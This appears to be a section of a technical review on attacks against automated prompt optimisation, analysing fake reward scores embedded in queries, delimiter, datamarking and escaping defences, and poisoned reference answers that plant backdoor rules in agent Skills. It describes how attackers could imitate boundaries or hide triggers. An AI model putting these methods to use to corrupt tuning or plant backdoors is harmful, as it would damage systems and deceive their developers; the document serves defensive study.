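Suppose a visitor to the library help desk asks for another borrower's home address and types a 10 after the question. The assistant refuses, and the evaluator gives the refusal a 6. The optimiser then receives both numbers. If it mistakes the 10 for the evaluator's score, the visitor has probably gained nothing, because the optimiser will treat the 10 as a high score for refusing.

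A real score depends on the answer, but the attacker has to write the fake score f before the answer exists. The fake scores therefore push the prompt towards harmful answers only if the 10s mostly appear beside answers that comply and the 0s beside answers that don't. They might also lead the optimiser to a cruder rule, that the prompt should prioritise satisfying dangerous requests, but no run tested for this.

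In TextGrad, the confusion can happen in the call that writes the new prompt. In the template that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published, this call receives the conversation, followed by the criticism inside a pair of feedback tags. Its instructions are to improve the prompt using whatever is in those tags, and the false score imitates the tags. The template also puts the query inside separate tags that mark it as input to the target model. The model writing the new prompt could use these to reject the false score if it read them carefully. The instructions also warn that the feedback may be noisy.

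The error can also enter one call earlier, in the call that criticises the system prompt. That call also receives the query, and if it treats the false score as real, its criticism will reflect that score. The criticism then reaches the next call inside the genuine feedback tags, together with the criticisms from the other queries in the batch. Zhao and colleagues do not establish which call misreads the score.

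### Results

The table compares each fake reward run with the matching run without fake rewards, where one exists. All runs used TextGrad and GPT-4.1, and each condition was run once.

| Metric | Training queries | Fake rewards | ASR before tuning | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | All from HarmBench | No | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Helpfulness | All from HarmBench | Yes | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
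| Correctness | All from HarmBench | No | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | All from HarmBench | Yes | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Helpfulness | 10% from HarmBench | No | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Helpfulness | 10% from HarmBench | Yes | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

With the helpfulness metric, the worst prompt of the attacked run led the target model to fulfil about 90 of the 300 test requests. That prompt told the model to keep refusals to a minimum. With the correctness metric, the worst prompt led the model to fulfil about 168 requests.

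In the last run, nine in ten queries came from WildGuardMix, a public data set that Zhao and colleagues describe as mostly benign. They wanted to know whether the attack still works when harmful requests are rare, because training data full of them would be easier to notice.

### The premises behind the attack

For a fake reward to do harm in a deployed system, five things have to be true:

1. The attacker's queries enter the tuning data.
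2. The attacker can guess which queries will draw harmful answers.
3. The optimiser cannot reliably tell query text from feedback.
4. A few misread batches are enough to change the prompt.
5. Nobody checks the new prompt before use.

A defender needs to make only one of these conditions false. The experiment mainly tests whether the optimiser confuses queries with feedback, and assumes that most of the other conditions hold.

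A vendor that tunes prompts on customer traffic lets outsiders add queries, but a customer can put false scores only in their own queries. In the experiment, every query carried a false score. The optimiser also processed each poisoned query about five times, since it ran fifty rounds of ten queries on only 100 training requests. The experiment therefore resembles an attack by someone who maintains a shared data set more than an attack by a customer. In a tool such as Promptomatix, where a model generates the training examples, an outsider would have no obvious way to add queries.

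Zhao and colleagues assume that an attacker can probe a customer-facing system to learn which queries draw harmful answers, because such a system accepts any input. That seems reasonable for a system whose behaviour stays the same. But the target model fulfilled only 7% of the test requests under the starting prompt. If the training requests were similar, about seven of the 100 drew harmful answers at first, so either the attacker gave very few fake scores of 10 or most of those scores were initially attached to requests the model refused. The team does not report how many requests got each score, how it estimated the risk, or how often the estimates were right.

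The guesses can also go out of date. Each new prompt changes which requests the model fulfils, and an outsider can probe only the deployed system, not the prompts that last a single round during tuning. If a new prompt makes the model start complying with harmful requests, more of the 10s would appear beside harmful answers, which could reinforce the change. A stricter prompt would have the opposite effect. The outcome of an attack might therefore depend heavily on the first few rounds, but a single run isn't enough to tell.

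The rise in the highest ASR from 0.05 to 0.30 is the main evidence that the false score influences the optimiser. This is a little surprising because the real score was in the same batch, and real scores averaged about 0.55, so a 10 should have stood out. Marking the queries brought ΔASR down to 0.07, which also suggests that the optimiser was confusing text in the queries with real feedback. But it is probably too strong to say that the optimiser cannot tell them apart. If it only partly distinguishes them, it may give some weight to both scores, and that could be enough for the attack to work.

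The attack has an unstated requirement that the attacker know how the program formats its scores. The false score imitated TextGrad's tags, which appear in a public template. An outsider attacking a private program would have to guess the format, and none of the runs tested a wrong guess.

In the run without fake rewards, one batch of harmful queries was enough for the optimiser to write a safety rule. A batch without fake rewards can therefore also repair a prompt that the previous batch damaged, but in the main attacked run every batch contained fake rewards. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about what a few bad batches would do.

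The attacked run also looks uneven. The ASR rose from the previous round in 44% of rounds, compared with 49% in the run without fake rewards, so the peak of 0.30 must have come from larger rises rather than more frequent ones. Zhao and colleagues also plot the ASR over the whole run, which is a better guide to the typical prompt than the peak alone.

These runs do not appear to have used a validation gate, which would at least sometimes raise the number of corrupted items an attacker needs. Koh and colleagues tested a gate with clean data against poisoned reference answers. It kept the attacker's rule out in one run with 10 of 100 training references poisoned, but not in three runs with 120 of 400 poisoned. Fake rewards might behave differently because they don't change the reference answers.

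**Checking the prompt before use.** Privacy may keep a vendor's staff from reading customers' queries, but they can still read the vendor's own system prompt. An instruction to keep refusals to a minimum would be hard to miss in a short prompt, but easier to miss in a long one. The prompt snapshots that Zhao and colleagues print from their tampering run each fill a page or more, with the dangerous lines among sensible advice about formatting and sources. Testing the prompt on a fixed set of harmful requests, as the researchers did after each round, is more reliable than reading it.

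Checking only the helpfulness score would be much less reliable. During the attack the real score averaged 0.57, below the 0.61 of the run without fake rewards but above the 0.55 of the starting prompt, so a developer who looked only at this number would see the average attacked prompt as an improvement. Selection is less of a problem for the defender than it is with tampered scores, where choosing the best-scoring prompt means choosing a dangerous one. Fake rewards may leave the evaluator's scores accurate, and then nothing in the selection step favours the most harmful prompt.

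### How much the comparisons support

Chance in the choice of test requests cannot explain the main result, a gap of 0.25 between the attacked and unattacked peaks, because a rate of 0.30 measured on 300 requests has a standard error below 0.03. It is unknown how much the peak would vary across repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding reduces this variation but does not remove it, and a small difference in an early prompt can affect every later one.

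There is also no control for the presence of odd text, such as a run with the same 10s and 0s attached to the queries at random. If the optimiser treats the false scores as feedback, random scores should give it no consistent reason to favour harmful answers, and the ASR should stay low. If the ASR rose anyway, the content of the scores would not be the cause. For instance, the presence of the tags might have kept the optimiser from writing the safety rule it wrote in the run without them.

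Zhao and colleagues describe the correctness result as a strong compounding effect, in which a weak metric and fake rewards do more damage together than either does alone. They do, but simple addition accounts for most of it. Changing the metric alone raised ΔASR by 0.20, from −0.02 to 0.18. Adding fake rewards alone raised it by 0.25. The sum predicts

−0.02 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.43

and the observed figure was 0.48. The extra 0.05 is about 15 test requests, roughly the size of the standard error for a comparison of four such rates. The two weaknesses seem to add up, which is bad enough, but these runs do not show that they amplify each other.

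The most striking claim in the study is that this combination exceeded what an attacker achieved with full control over the score. The claim rests on peaks of 0.56 and 0.54, or about 168 requests against 162. Near those values, the standard error of one rate is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 300) ≈ 0.03

and that of a difference between two independent rates is about 0.04, twice the gap. Both runs used the same 300 requests, which probably makes the true error somewhat smaller. But each figure is also the highest of fifty readings from a single run, which adds uncertainty that nobody has measured. Measured by ΔASR, the two attacks tie at 0.48.

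Even a clear win for fake rewards would not have shown that they are more powerful than control of the score. The attacker in the tampering experiment controls both the queries and the scores, and so can do everything the fake reward attacker can. The comparison covers only two particular false signals, and the fake reward run benefited from a metric that was already unsafe. A more cautious reading is that someone who can only write queries may, with an unlucky choice of metric, do about as much damage as someone who has taken over the scoring service. This is the part of the claim that matters to a defender, and it doesn't depend on the last two hundredths.

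### The run with mostly ordinary queries

The ΔASR of 0.10 with 10% harmful queries is the figure closest to a realistic deployment. It is also the hardest to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues compare it with the −0.02 from a run that had no fake rewards and used only harmful queries.

The second difference could matter a lot. When every query in the first batch was dangerous, the optimiser wrote a prompt that put safety first. If one query in ten comes from HarmBench, a random batch of ten would contain one dangerous query on average, and about a third of batches would contain none (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An optimiser given mostly ordinary questions is less likely to write a safety rule. It may instead tell the model to be as direct and complete as possible, which could raise the ASR even without an attack.

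The rise is probably real. If the true rate had stayed at 0.08 and each of the fifty readings were an independent sample of 300 requests, the highest reading would typically be about 0.12, but the observed peak was 0.18. To measure how much of the rise comes from the fake rewards would require a run with the same mixture but without them.

It is also unclear how much of the training data the attacker controls in this run. Zhao and colleagues label it "10% poison data", yet their general description has the attacker adding a score to every query, with a 0 on the low-risk ones. If the low-risk queries had a false 0 added, the attacker altered all the data, and the 10% refers only to the share of harmful requests. If they had no score added, the result is more worrying, because the attacker would have needed to control only a tenth of the queries. The team concludes that the attack "remains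 robust under stronger defenses", but the only obstacle in this run was that the harmful queries were diluted with low-risk ones.

### Three possible readers of the false score

The explanation so far assumes that the false score misleads the optimiser. But the score is part of the query, which two other components may read before the optimiser does.

The target model also reads the fake score at the end of a query, and may answer differently because of it, perhaps more compliantly or perhaps in a confused way. The test queries presumably contained no fake scores, so this effect could not raise the measured ASR directly. It could still change the answers in the training batches, and therefore what the optimiser learns from the real scores.

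The false score may also deceive the evaluator, which might give a higher rating if it reads a 10 in the request. The average helpfulness score before tuning was 0.55 both with and without fake rewards, which shows no sign of this effect. But it is unclear whether this average came from queries containing false scores, and an average would also hide opposite shifts from the 10s and the 0s.

A researcher could separate the three effects by giving f to one component at a time and deleting it from the text that the other two receive. If the run in which only the optimiser receives f reproduces most of the 0.23, the usual explanation is right. The result affects where a defence belongs, because marking the queries for the optimiser doesn't correct a worse answer the target model has already given or a wrong score the evaluator has already assigned. To prevent those errors, the program would have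 to remove or neutralise the false score before the target model or the evaluator receives it.

### No known replication

No other team seems to have published a replication of the fake reward attack on any optimiser or model. Zhao and colleagues tested Trace and GPT-5.1 only with tampered scores, so every fake reward result comes from TextGrad and a GPT-4.1 release from April 2025. Trace also passes queries to the optimiser as text, so it could plausibly have a similar weakness. But it formats that text quite differently, and GPT-5.1 was harder to steer with tampered scores, so it is unclear whether the attack would work on either.

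The closest later experiments tested other attacks. In one comparison, Koh and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, and the attacker changed only the wording of some training tasks, leaving the reference answers correct. The attacker added an open request for an extra spreadsheet edit whenever a certain marker appeared. In three runs, the tuned instructions never produced that edit in 120 tests. This is one case of a query-only attack failing on a recent system, but the added text contained no false score. Poisoned reference answers also failed on the same task, so it may simply have been hard to attack.

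*CPInj* (2026) is closer in its choice of optimiser. It examines a collaborative version of TextGrad, in which several participants tune prompts on their own data and a trusted server merges them into one shared prompt. One or more participants attack by submitting prompts that contain malicious instructions, aiming to make the shared prompt worse at its task. Because the attackers write part of the prompt directly, a successful attack would not show that an optimiser mistakes a query for a score.

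Cost may be one reason for the lack of repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues cite it as their reason for running each condition once. Testing 300 requests after each of fifty rounds takes 15,000 answers per run. A replication could avoid most of that expense by testing only the starting and final prompts. It would miss the peak, but a vendor would most likely deploy the final prompt.

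## Highlighting the boundary between queries and feedback

The fake reward attack works only if the prompt optimiser treats text in a query as feedback, so an obvious defence is to mark where each query begins and ends. Zhao and colleagues call this highlighting. Before the optimiser reads a batch, the program puts a `<query>` tag before each query and a closing tag after it, leaving the feedback unchanged. The tags don't remove a false score from a query, but they show that it is part of the query, because real scores appear only outside the tags.

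Highlighting wraps every query in full, without checking it for false scores. In one caption, Zhao and colleagues describe it as marking the potentially vulnerable parts of a query, which wrongly suggests that the program picks out suspicious sentences.

### A batch before and after

A query can contain something that looks like a score without anyone meaning harm. Suppose a parent writes to the library help desk and copies in two lines from a child's school report. Without highlighting, this invented item might reach the optimiser as follows:

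```
Item 1
Query: My daughter brought this home from school today.
Reading test
Score: 9
Which shelf should we start with?
Answer: Start with the blue shelf next to the window.
Score: 5
```

With highlighting, the same item looks like this:

```
Item 1
Query: <query>My daughter brought this home from school today.
Reading test
Score: 9
Which shelf should we start with?</query>
Answer: Start with the blue shelf next to the window.
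Score: 5
```

The tags make it clear that the 9 is part of what the parent wrote. Without them, the 9 is on its own line with the same label as the evaluator's 5, so the optimiser can identify the feedback only by the order of the lines.

TextGrad's published template already puts the query inside tags, so it is slightly puzzling that a second pair should help. The existing tags present the query as input to the target model, and perhaps the optimiser doesn't use them to determine where feedback can appear. A plainer label may also be easier to notice. Zhao and colleagues tried only one kind of tag and did not test adding a sentence to explain it, so it is unclear how much the wording matters.

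The program also needs to tag the query before TextGrad criticises the system prompt. If it adds the tags only for the later call that rewrites the prompt, TextGrad can still treat a false score as real when it produces the criticism.

### What the defender and the attacker can do

Zhao and colleagues set out their assumptions in an appendix on the defence model:

| | Can | Cannot, or does not |
|---|---|---|
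| Defender | Fix the format in which each batch reaches the optimiser | Change model weights or scores; inspect, filter or label individual queries; remove anything from a query |
| Attacker | Supply or change some of the queries and write false scores into them | Change the format that the program imposes, or reach the real feedback channel |

Privacy and scale limit what the defender can do. A vendor that is not allowed to read its customers' queries can still wrap them in tags with a few lines of code. This is an advantage over any defence that depends on someone reviewing the queries.

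Highlighting addresses only the confusion between queries and feedback. Because the defender leaves the scores unchanged, highlighting does not protect against score tampering, a badly chosen metric or a poisoned reference answer. The experiment was harsher than the defence's assumptions in one respect, because every query in the test carried a false score, whereas the attacker is assumed to control only some of the queries.

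### How much of the attack it removed

Zhao and colleagues tested highlighting in a single run, with TextGrad, GPT-4.1, the helpfulness metric and the harmful training queries from their main fake reward run.

| Run | ASR before tuning | Highest ASR | ΔASR | Rounds in which the ASR rose | Average helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no highlighting | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 49% | 0.61 |
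| Fake rewards, no highlighting | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 44% | 0.57 |
| Fake rewards, highlighting | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 44% | 0.61 |
| No attack, highlighting | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |

In the worst round, the target model fulfilled about 45 of the 300 harmful test requests with highlighting and about 90 without it. This difference of 0.15 in the fulfilment rate has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so it is too large to be explained by the choice of test requests, though each figure comes from a single tuning run. Zhao and colleagues reported the same main figures in an October 2025 preprint.

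The share of the attack that highlighting removed depends on the baseline. The attack raised ΔASR from −0.02 to 0.23, so

effect of the attack = 0.23 − (−0.02) = 0.25

effect removed = 0.23 − 0.07 = 0.16

share removed = 0.16 / 0.25 = 64%

Going from 0.23 to 0.07 is a reduction of about 70%, but that figure treats an unchanged ASR as the best possible result. Without an attack, tuning made the system slightly safer, and highlighting did not restore that improvement. The worst defended prompt still let through about twice as many harmful requests as the untuned prompt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence reduces fake reward attacks but does not fully prevent them.

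The paper also includes an excerpt from a prompt written under the defence, which instructs the model to be ethical and to follow legal and platform guidelines strictly. The attacked prompt, by contrast, instructed the model to keep refusals to a minimum. But the paper does not identify the round the excerpt comes from, so the defended prompt with an ASR of 0.15 may have read quite differently.

The remaining effect could have several causes. The optimiser may still give some weight to a number inside the tags. The false score may also have affected the target model or the evaluator directly. Or the target model may have repeated the end of a query in its answer, where highlighting does not mark it. A defender could deal with the repeated text by putting answers in their own tags, although no run tested this.

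The single run leaves out the conditions that matter most to a defender. Fake rewards pushed the highest ASR to 0.56 with the correctness metric, and nobody has tried highlighting there. Highlighting is unlikely to lower that figure much below 0.27, the highest ASR with the same metric and no fake rewards. It is also untested with mostly ordinary queries, with Trace and with GPT-5.1.

### Is it a free lunch?

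Zhao and colleagues call highlighting nearly a "free lunch" apart from the extra tokens for the tags. Each query needs only two short tags, so the defence adds few tokens. Their evidence that it has no other drawback is an average helpfulness score of 0.61 with highlighting, the same as in the run with no attack and 0.04 above the undefended run.

This comparison does not include a run with highlighting and no attack, so it cannot show how highlighting affects a system that nobody is attacking. Most developers who adopt the tags will be running such a system most of the time. If highlighting slightly lowered the score on clean data but also stopped an attack that would have lowered it more, the published figures would look much the same.

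The queries are a bigger problem because every training query was a harmful request. The helpfulness score therefore measures how highly the reward model rated answers to harmful requests, and a good answer to many of them is a careful refusal. The test included no benchmark of ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show whether an assistant still answers ordinary questions well, which is what a library, a shop or a software company wants to know.

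The helpfulness rating may also not be separate evidence from the ASR, since Zhao and colleagues suggest that it partly measures safety. If it does, a defence that makes the target model refuse dangerous requests more often will raise the rating for that reason alone. The recovery from 0.57 to 0.61 and the fall in the ASR would then be two measurements of the same change, and the rating would be weak evidence of usefulness.

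Before any tuning, the attacked run scored 0.55 without highlighting and 0.54 with it. If the tags go only to the optimiser, the two scores should be equal, because the optimiser has not yet changed anything. Rounding or the slight randomness that remains in greedy decoding could explain the difference, but either way, differences of 0.01 in this column are not meaningful.

A fair test would run all four combinations of attack and highlighting on an ordinary task, such as the object counting or school mathematics that TextGrad's developers used, and repeat each several times. For two conditions compared with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of runs needed per condition is about

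n ≈ 16 σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the final score between runs and δ is the smallest loss worth detecting. If both were 0.02, each condition would need about 16 runs. The true σ is unknown. Each run would be much cheaper than the published ones, since it would need no safety test after every round.

Adding two tags seems unlikely to do much damage. The optimiser might mention the tags in the system prompt it writes, for instance by telling the target model to answer whatever is inside them, even though real customers' questions will arrive without tags. A developer would probably notice such a line and delete it. It is therefore reasonable to guess that highlighting does little harm, but the experiment does not rule out side effects.

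### Could an attacker imitate the boundary?

The defence model assumes that the attacker cannot change the program's formatting, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a false score stays confined to the query. The assumption holds for the program, which always puts its tags in the right places regardless of what a customer types. But the optimiser receives one string of text, in which a closing tag typed by a customer looks the same as the program's own. If a query contains such a tag, the optimiser may treat the rest of the query as text outside it.

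The experiment did not test an attacker who adapts to the tags. It reused the false scores from the undefended run, which were written without regard to the tags, so the ΔASR of 0.07 describes an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't respond to it. An attacker could easily learn or guess the tag, because it is fixed, has an obvious name and is described in a published paper.

Other software has long had the same problem, and the usual remedy is escaping. The program replaces any character that has a special meaning with a harmless code before it adds its own markers. If a library user asks what the `<query>` tag in the catalogue's export file means, the program turns the tag into `&lt;query&gt;`, as web pages do to display such characters, and then wraps the question in real tags. After escaping, no query can contain an exact copy of either tag.

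Escaping goes slightly beyond the defence model, which treats the content of a query as untouchable, but it requires no human review. The optimiser sees a distorted version of any query that contains code or markup, and may copy the distortion into an example in the system prompt. The program can limit the damage by escaping only the optimiser's copy, so that the target model and the evaluator still read the original. If answers have tags as well, the program should treat them in the same way.

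The guarantee is also weaker than in ordinary software. A web browser follows fixed parsing rules, so it treats anything other than the exact marker as plain text. A language model has no such rules and might treat an escaped tag, or a phrase such as "end of query", as a real boundary.

The program can make the marker unpredictable instead of cleaning the query. It generates a random string for each batch and includes it in both tags. An attacker who wrote the query earlier cannot know the string, and 16 random hexadecimal digits give 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possibilities. This method leaves the customer's text intact, which matters for a system that handles a lot of code.

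Random markers have drawbacks. The optimiser needs an instruction that explains them, and a meaningless string may be a weaker cue than the word "query", so it makes sense to add the string to the word rather than replace it. The program must use a new string for every batch, because the optimiser could copy an old one into the system prompt, and a customer might then persuade the assistant to reveal it. This makes a run harder to reproduce exactly unless the developer records the strings.

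Neither remedy helps if the optimiser identifies the boundary correctly but the false score still influences it. Similarly, people's guesses can shift towards an estimate they know to be worthless. Such influence could account for part of the 36% of the attack's effect that remained after highlighting, and better tags would not remove that part.

### Spotlighting, the older version of the idea

The defence that Zhao and colleagues call novel is new in prompt tuning, but the technique is older. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) developed a family of methods for marking untrusted text. Zhao and colleagues do not cite that paper, though Keegan Hines of Microsoft is an author of both.

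Spotlighting protects a model that has to process a web page, an email or another outside document, which may contain hidden instructions. Each method marks the document and adds a passage to the system prompt explaining the mark. There are three versions:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before the document and another after it. Highlighting is a version of this.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that a library question becomes `Is^the^reading^room^open^on^Sunday?`.
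- Encoding converts the document into another notation, such as base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

With delimiting, an attacker could copy the delimiter to make the document appear to end early. Datamarking and encoding avoid this weakness because they mark the whole document, including any text the attacker has added.

Hines and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with one keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised these documents without protection, the instruction worked about 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

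Datamarking did not measurably lower performance on four standard language tests. Encoding badly hurt the performance of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 handled it well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended datamarking as a minimum and encoding for the most capable models. They advised against delimiting because other methods are more effective and also easy to implement. They also warned that an attacker who learned the system prompt could easily get around delimiters by adding their own.

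All these figures come from testing one very simple attack on models from 2023 and earlier, so they are mainly of historical interest. The recommendation still raises a fair question about highlighting, because Zhao and colleagues adopted the version that the earlier team had found weakest and did not report trying the others.

Datamarking would be easy to add to a tuning loop, since only the optimiser's copy of the query has to change. Hines and colleagues suggest using a character that Unicode reserves for private use as the marker. Ordinary text should never contain it, and the program can delete any copy it finds before adding its own. However, the optimiser learns from the queries, so it might treat the marks as part of the customers' writing and produce a prompt for customers who write that way. Encoding would carry a greater risk of misleading the optimiser, because a decoding error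 would change the question it works from. No published experiment seems to have tried either method in prompt tuning.

Microsoft has since built spotlighting into its products. Microsoft (2025) describes it as a preventive measure in a layered defence that also includes hardened system prompts and tools that detect attacks. The company also offers it to developers as part of Prompt Shields, its service for detecting injected instructions. According to Cyber Security News, the delimiting mode uses randomised delimiters, which would answer the objection that an attacker might learn them in advance.

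### Delimiters on newer models

More recent tests of delimiters come from related problems, mostly involving agents that read untrusted files. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a language model operates a computer through typed commands while files, program output and other material contain hostile instructions. It tests several defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks chosen because agents did especially badly on them.

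One defence, called delimiter isolation, puts a labelled marker before and after everything the agent reads. For a file, the label identifies the text as file content. After the closing marker, the defence adds a sentence telling the agent not to follow instructions from untrusted data. Averaged over the five models, delimiter isolation lowered the attack success rate by 32.5 percentage points, from 58.2% without a defence to about 26%.

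| Model | Attack success with delimiters | Reported loss in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Lower | 3.6 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | Lower | 18.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Lower | Not given |
| Qwen3-4B | Lower | Not given |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Lower | Not given |

The loss for Gemma-3-12B is the clearest evidence that delimiters can hurt performance. An agent reads far more marked text over a long task than a prompt optimiser reads in one batch, so the loss in prompt tuning may well be smaller. But a developer who changes the optimiser model cannot assume that a result from GPT-4.1 will still hold.

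The comparison has some weaknesses. For four of the five models, the team tested delimiters on only seven of the ten tasks, and some of the undefended baselines covered a different set of tasks. GPT-4o-mini judged which attacks succeeded. In a separate check against human labels, it missed 24 of the 60 cases in which people thought the agent had complied. That sample deliberately included many cases on which judge models disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary runs is probably lower.

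Nguyen and colleagues got a larger reduction, to 14.3%, by marking the user's real instruction instead. They put it in brackets, told the agent to follow nothing else, and repeated a short reminder after everything the agent read. The equivalent in prompt tuning would be to mark the real scores, tell the optimiser that only those count, and repeat this at the end of each item. A developer could combine this with highlighting if the marks around the scores are also unpredictable.

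Plain delimiters removed about half of the successful attacks in the 2024 experiment, 56% in INFUSE, and 64% of the rise in ΔASR in the prompt-tuning experiment. The three studies measured different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, delimiters did not come close to stopping the attack in any of them.

### Text that misleads without giving an order

Most research on delimiters is about hostile instructions, but a fake reward is false information. The optimiser can follow the developer's instructions exactly and still go wrong, because the fake reward makes a harmful answer look successful. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) studied a more closely related problem in *Reasoning Hijacking*, though not in prompt tuning.

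Liu and colleagues asked models to classify emails as spam or not, comments as toxic or not, and film reviews as positive or negative. Some attacks added an order to give the wrong label. Their own attack, called Criteria Attack, instead added false standards for making the decision, along with invented reasoning, while leaving the task itself unchanged. For example, a spam email might come with a claim that only emails containing active links now count as spam. They counted how often an attack turned a correct classification into a wrong one.

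Even the prompts labelled undefended put the untrusted text between two rows of dashes and told the model so. With only this marking, a simple order to ignore the instructions succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases on Gemma-3-27B, and in 9% to 42% on the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The experiment had no version without the dashes, so it doesn't show whether they helped, but they were not enough to protect the larger model.

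Liu and colleagues then added one of three defences to the dashes: a warning that malicious users might try to change the instructions, a reminder not to obey commands in the text, or a repetition of the task after the text. On Gemma-3-27B, the warning cut the success rate of the simple order to between 2% and 22%. This suggests that explaining why the boundary matters can protect a model more than the boundary itself does, and such an explanation would be easy to add to highlighting.

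The same defences did very little against false standards. Criteria Attack succeeded in 94% to 96% of cases on Gemma-3-27B, whichever defence was in place. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded in 78% to 93% of cases without an added defence and 73% to 94% with one. In a related test, Liu and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B harmless extra instructions, such as returning the answer in a particular format. The model followed three of the four kinds 98% of the time while under attack, so a developer who checked only that it was still doing its assigned task would have noticed nothing wrong.

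The comparison with fake rewards is imperfect because a fake reward is only a number, whereas the false standards came with a long, persuasive argument and tags that imitated instructions. Some of the models may therefore have misread the boundary as well. When the researchers left out the invented reasoning, attack success fell to between 35% and 62% on Qwen3-4B with no added defence. An optimiser can also apply a simple rule that scores inside a query never count, while a spam filter has to study an email's content to classify it. Highlighting may therefore work better against fake rewards than these results suggest, and the fall from 0.23 to 0.07 is consistent with this.

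None of this evidence covers an attacker who studies highlighting and adapts to it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at Google DeepMind in which many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed when the attacker changed the attacks slightly to get around them.

### Training a model to respect the boundary

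How well a marker in the text works depends on how reliably the model responds to it, which developers can improve through training. StruQ, a method from 2025, puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate parts of a fixed format and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the trusted part. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to text containing a hostile instruction, teaching it to prefer the response that ignores the instruction.

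Nguyen and colleagues tested a later version, Meta-SecAlign, by substituting it for the ordinary model it was based on. Across 400 combinations of attack and task, the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 11.5% with 8 billion parameters and from 29.6% to 7.8% with 70 billion. The larger ordinary model was slightly easier to attack than the smaller one, so a safer starting point does not explain the larger model's lower final rate.

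Training is again less effective when the hostile text contains no instruction. Liu and colleagues ran six instruction-based attacks on three tasks against StruQ and SecAlign. In 33 of the 36 combinations, the attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time. The false standards succeeded in 47% to 59% of cases against StruQ and in 15% to 55% against SecAlign. Both methods train a model to ignore instructions in data, but a model that does so can still treat false statements in that data as true.

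For the same reason, a developer shouldn't assume that a model trained in this way would reject a fake reward. No published work appears to have tested such a model as a prompt optimiser. Many developers also can't train one, because they use a commercial model whose weights they cannot change. Those who can could build training examples specifically for prompt tuning. Each example would contain a batch with false scores in some of the queries, and training would reward the optimiser for writing the same system prompt as it would have written without the false scores.

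Such training need not make the optimiser worse at its job. Shi and colleagues found that training Gemini on examples of attacks made it harder to manipulate without a noticeable loss on other tasks, although they do not consider it a sufficient defence on its own. The main danger for a prompt optimiser is probably that it learns to ignore queries altogether. It has to read them closely to find out what customers need, and should disregard only the scores written inside them.

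## Poisoned reference answers and the lasting rules they produce

Highlighting keeps a prompt optimiser from treating a customer's text as a score, but it cannot help when a genuine score is based on a false reference answer. Suppose the library tunes its assistant on a question bank that many libraries share. A contributor adds a few dozen questions that all contain the same made-up shelf code, and gives "Ask at desk 4" as the correct answer to each. The assistant answers these questions sensibly, and the evaluator marks every answer wrong. Because the code and the desk always appear together, the optimiser may try to correct the errors with a rule that sends anyone who types the code to desk 4, and other visitors would never see that rule applied.

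A hidden rule of this kind is a backdoor, and the text that sets it off is its trigger. Whether the optimiser writes such a rule and whether it lasts depend on the details of the tuning program.

### SkillOpt and its Skills

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, built a tuning program for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a file editor. The program doesn't rewrite a whole system prompt. It edits a Skill, a reusable file of procedures, formatting rules and warnings that the target model reads before every task. One step works as follows:

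1. The target model attempts a batch of tasks, 40 by default, with the current Skill, and the evaluator scores the results.
2. The optimiser separates failures from successes and reads them in groups of eight. For each group it proposes additions, deletions or replacements.
3. It merges the proposals, gives priority to those that correct failures, and filters out duplicates and suggestions that fit only one example.
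4. It ranks what is left and keeps only the top few edits. This limit, the edit budget, starts at four by default and falls to two.
5. The program applies the chosen edits together to a copy of the Skill and scores the copy on validation data. The validation gate accepts it only if the score is strictly higher, so a tie counts as a rejection.

After each pass through the training data, the optimiser also makes a slow update. It compares results on the same tasks under the previous Skill and the current one, then writes longer-term advice into a protected part of the file that ordinary edits cannot change.

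With GPT-5.5 as the target model, SkillOpt raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%. The final Skills came from only one to four accepted edits, and a single accepted edit can have a very large effect. On one benchmark of questions about office documents, one edit accounted for a gain of 39 points.

Skills also work outside the setting that produced them. A spreadsheet Skill that SkillOpt tuned in one coding tool, Codex, raised accuracy in another, Claude Code, from 22.1% to 81.8%. Copying a Skill to another tool would also copy any backdoor in it, although it is unclear whether the backdoor would still work.

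### The stages between a false answer and a working backdoor

A false answer in the training data does not automatically become a rule. Koh and colleagues followed attempted backdoors through eight stages of SkillOpt, and a backdoor can fail at any of them.

| Stage | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Recognition | The optimiser's notes connect the trigger with the attacker's output |
| Exact proposal | A proposed edit states both the trigger and the exact output |
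| Merging | The edit is still there after the optimiser combines the proposals |
| Ranking | The edit falls within the edit budget |
| Candidate | The new copy of the Skill contains the edit |
| Promotion | The copy beats the current Skill on the validation data |
| Retention | The final Skill still contains the rule |
| Activation | The target model obeys the rule on new inputs with the trigger, and not on inputs without it |

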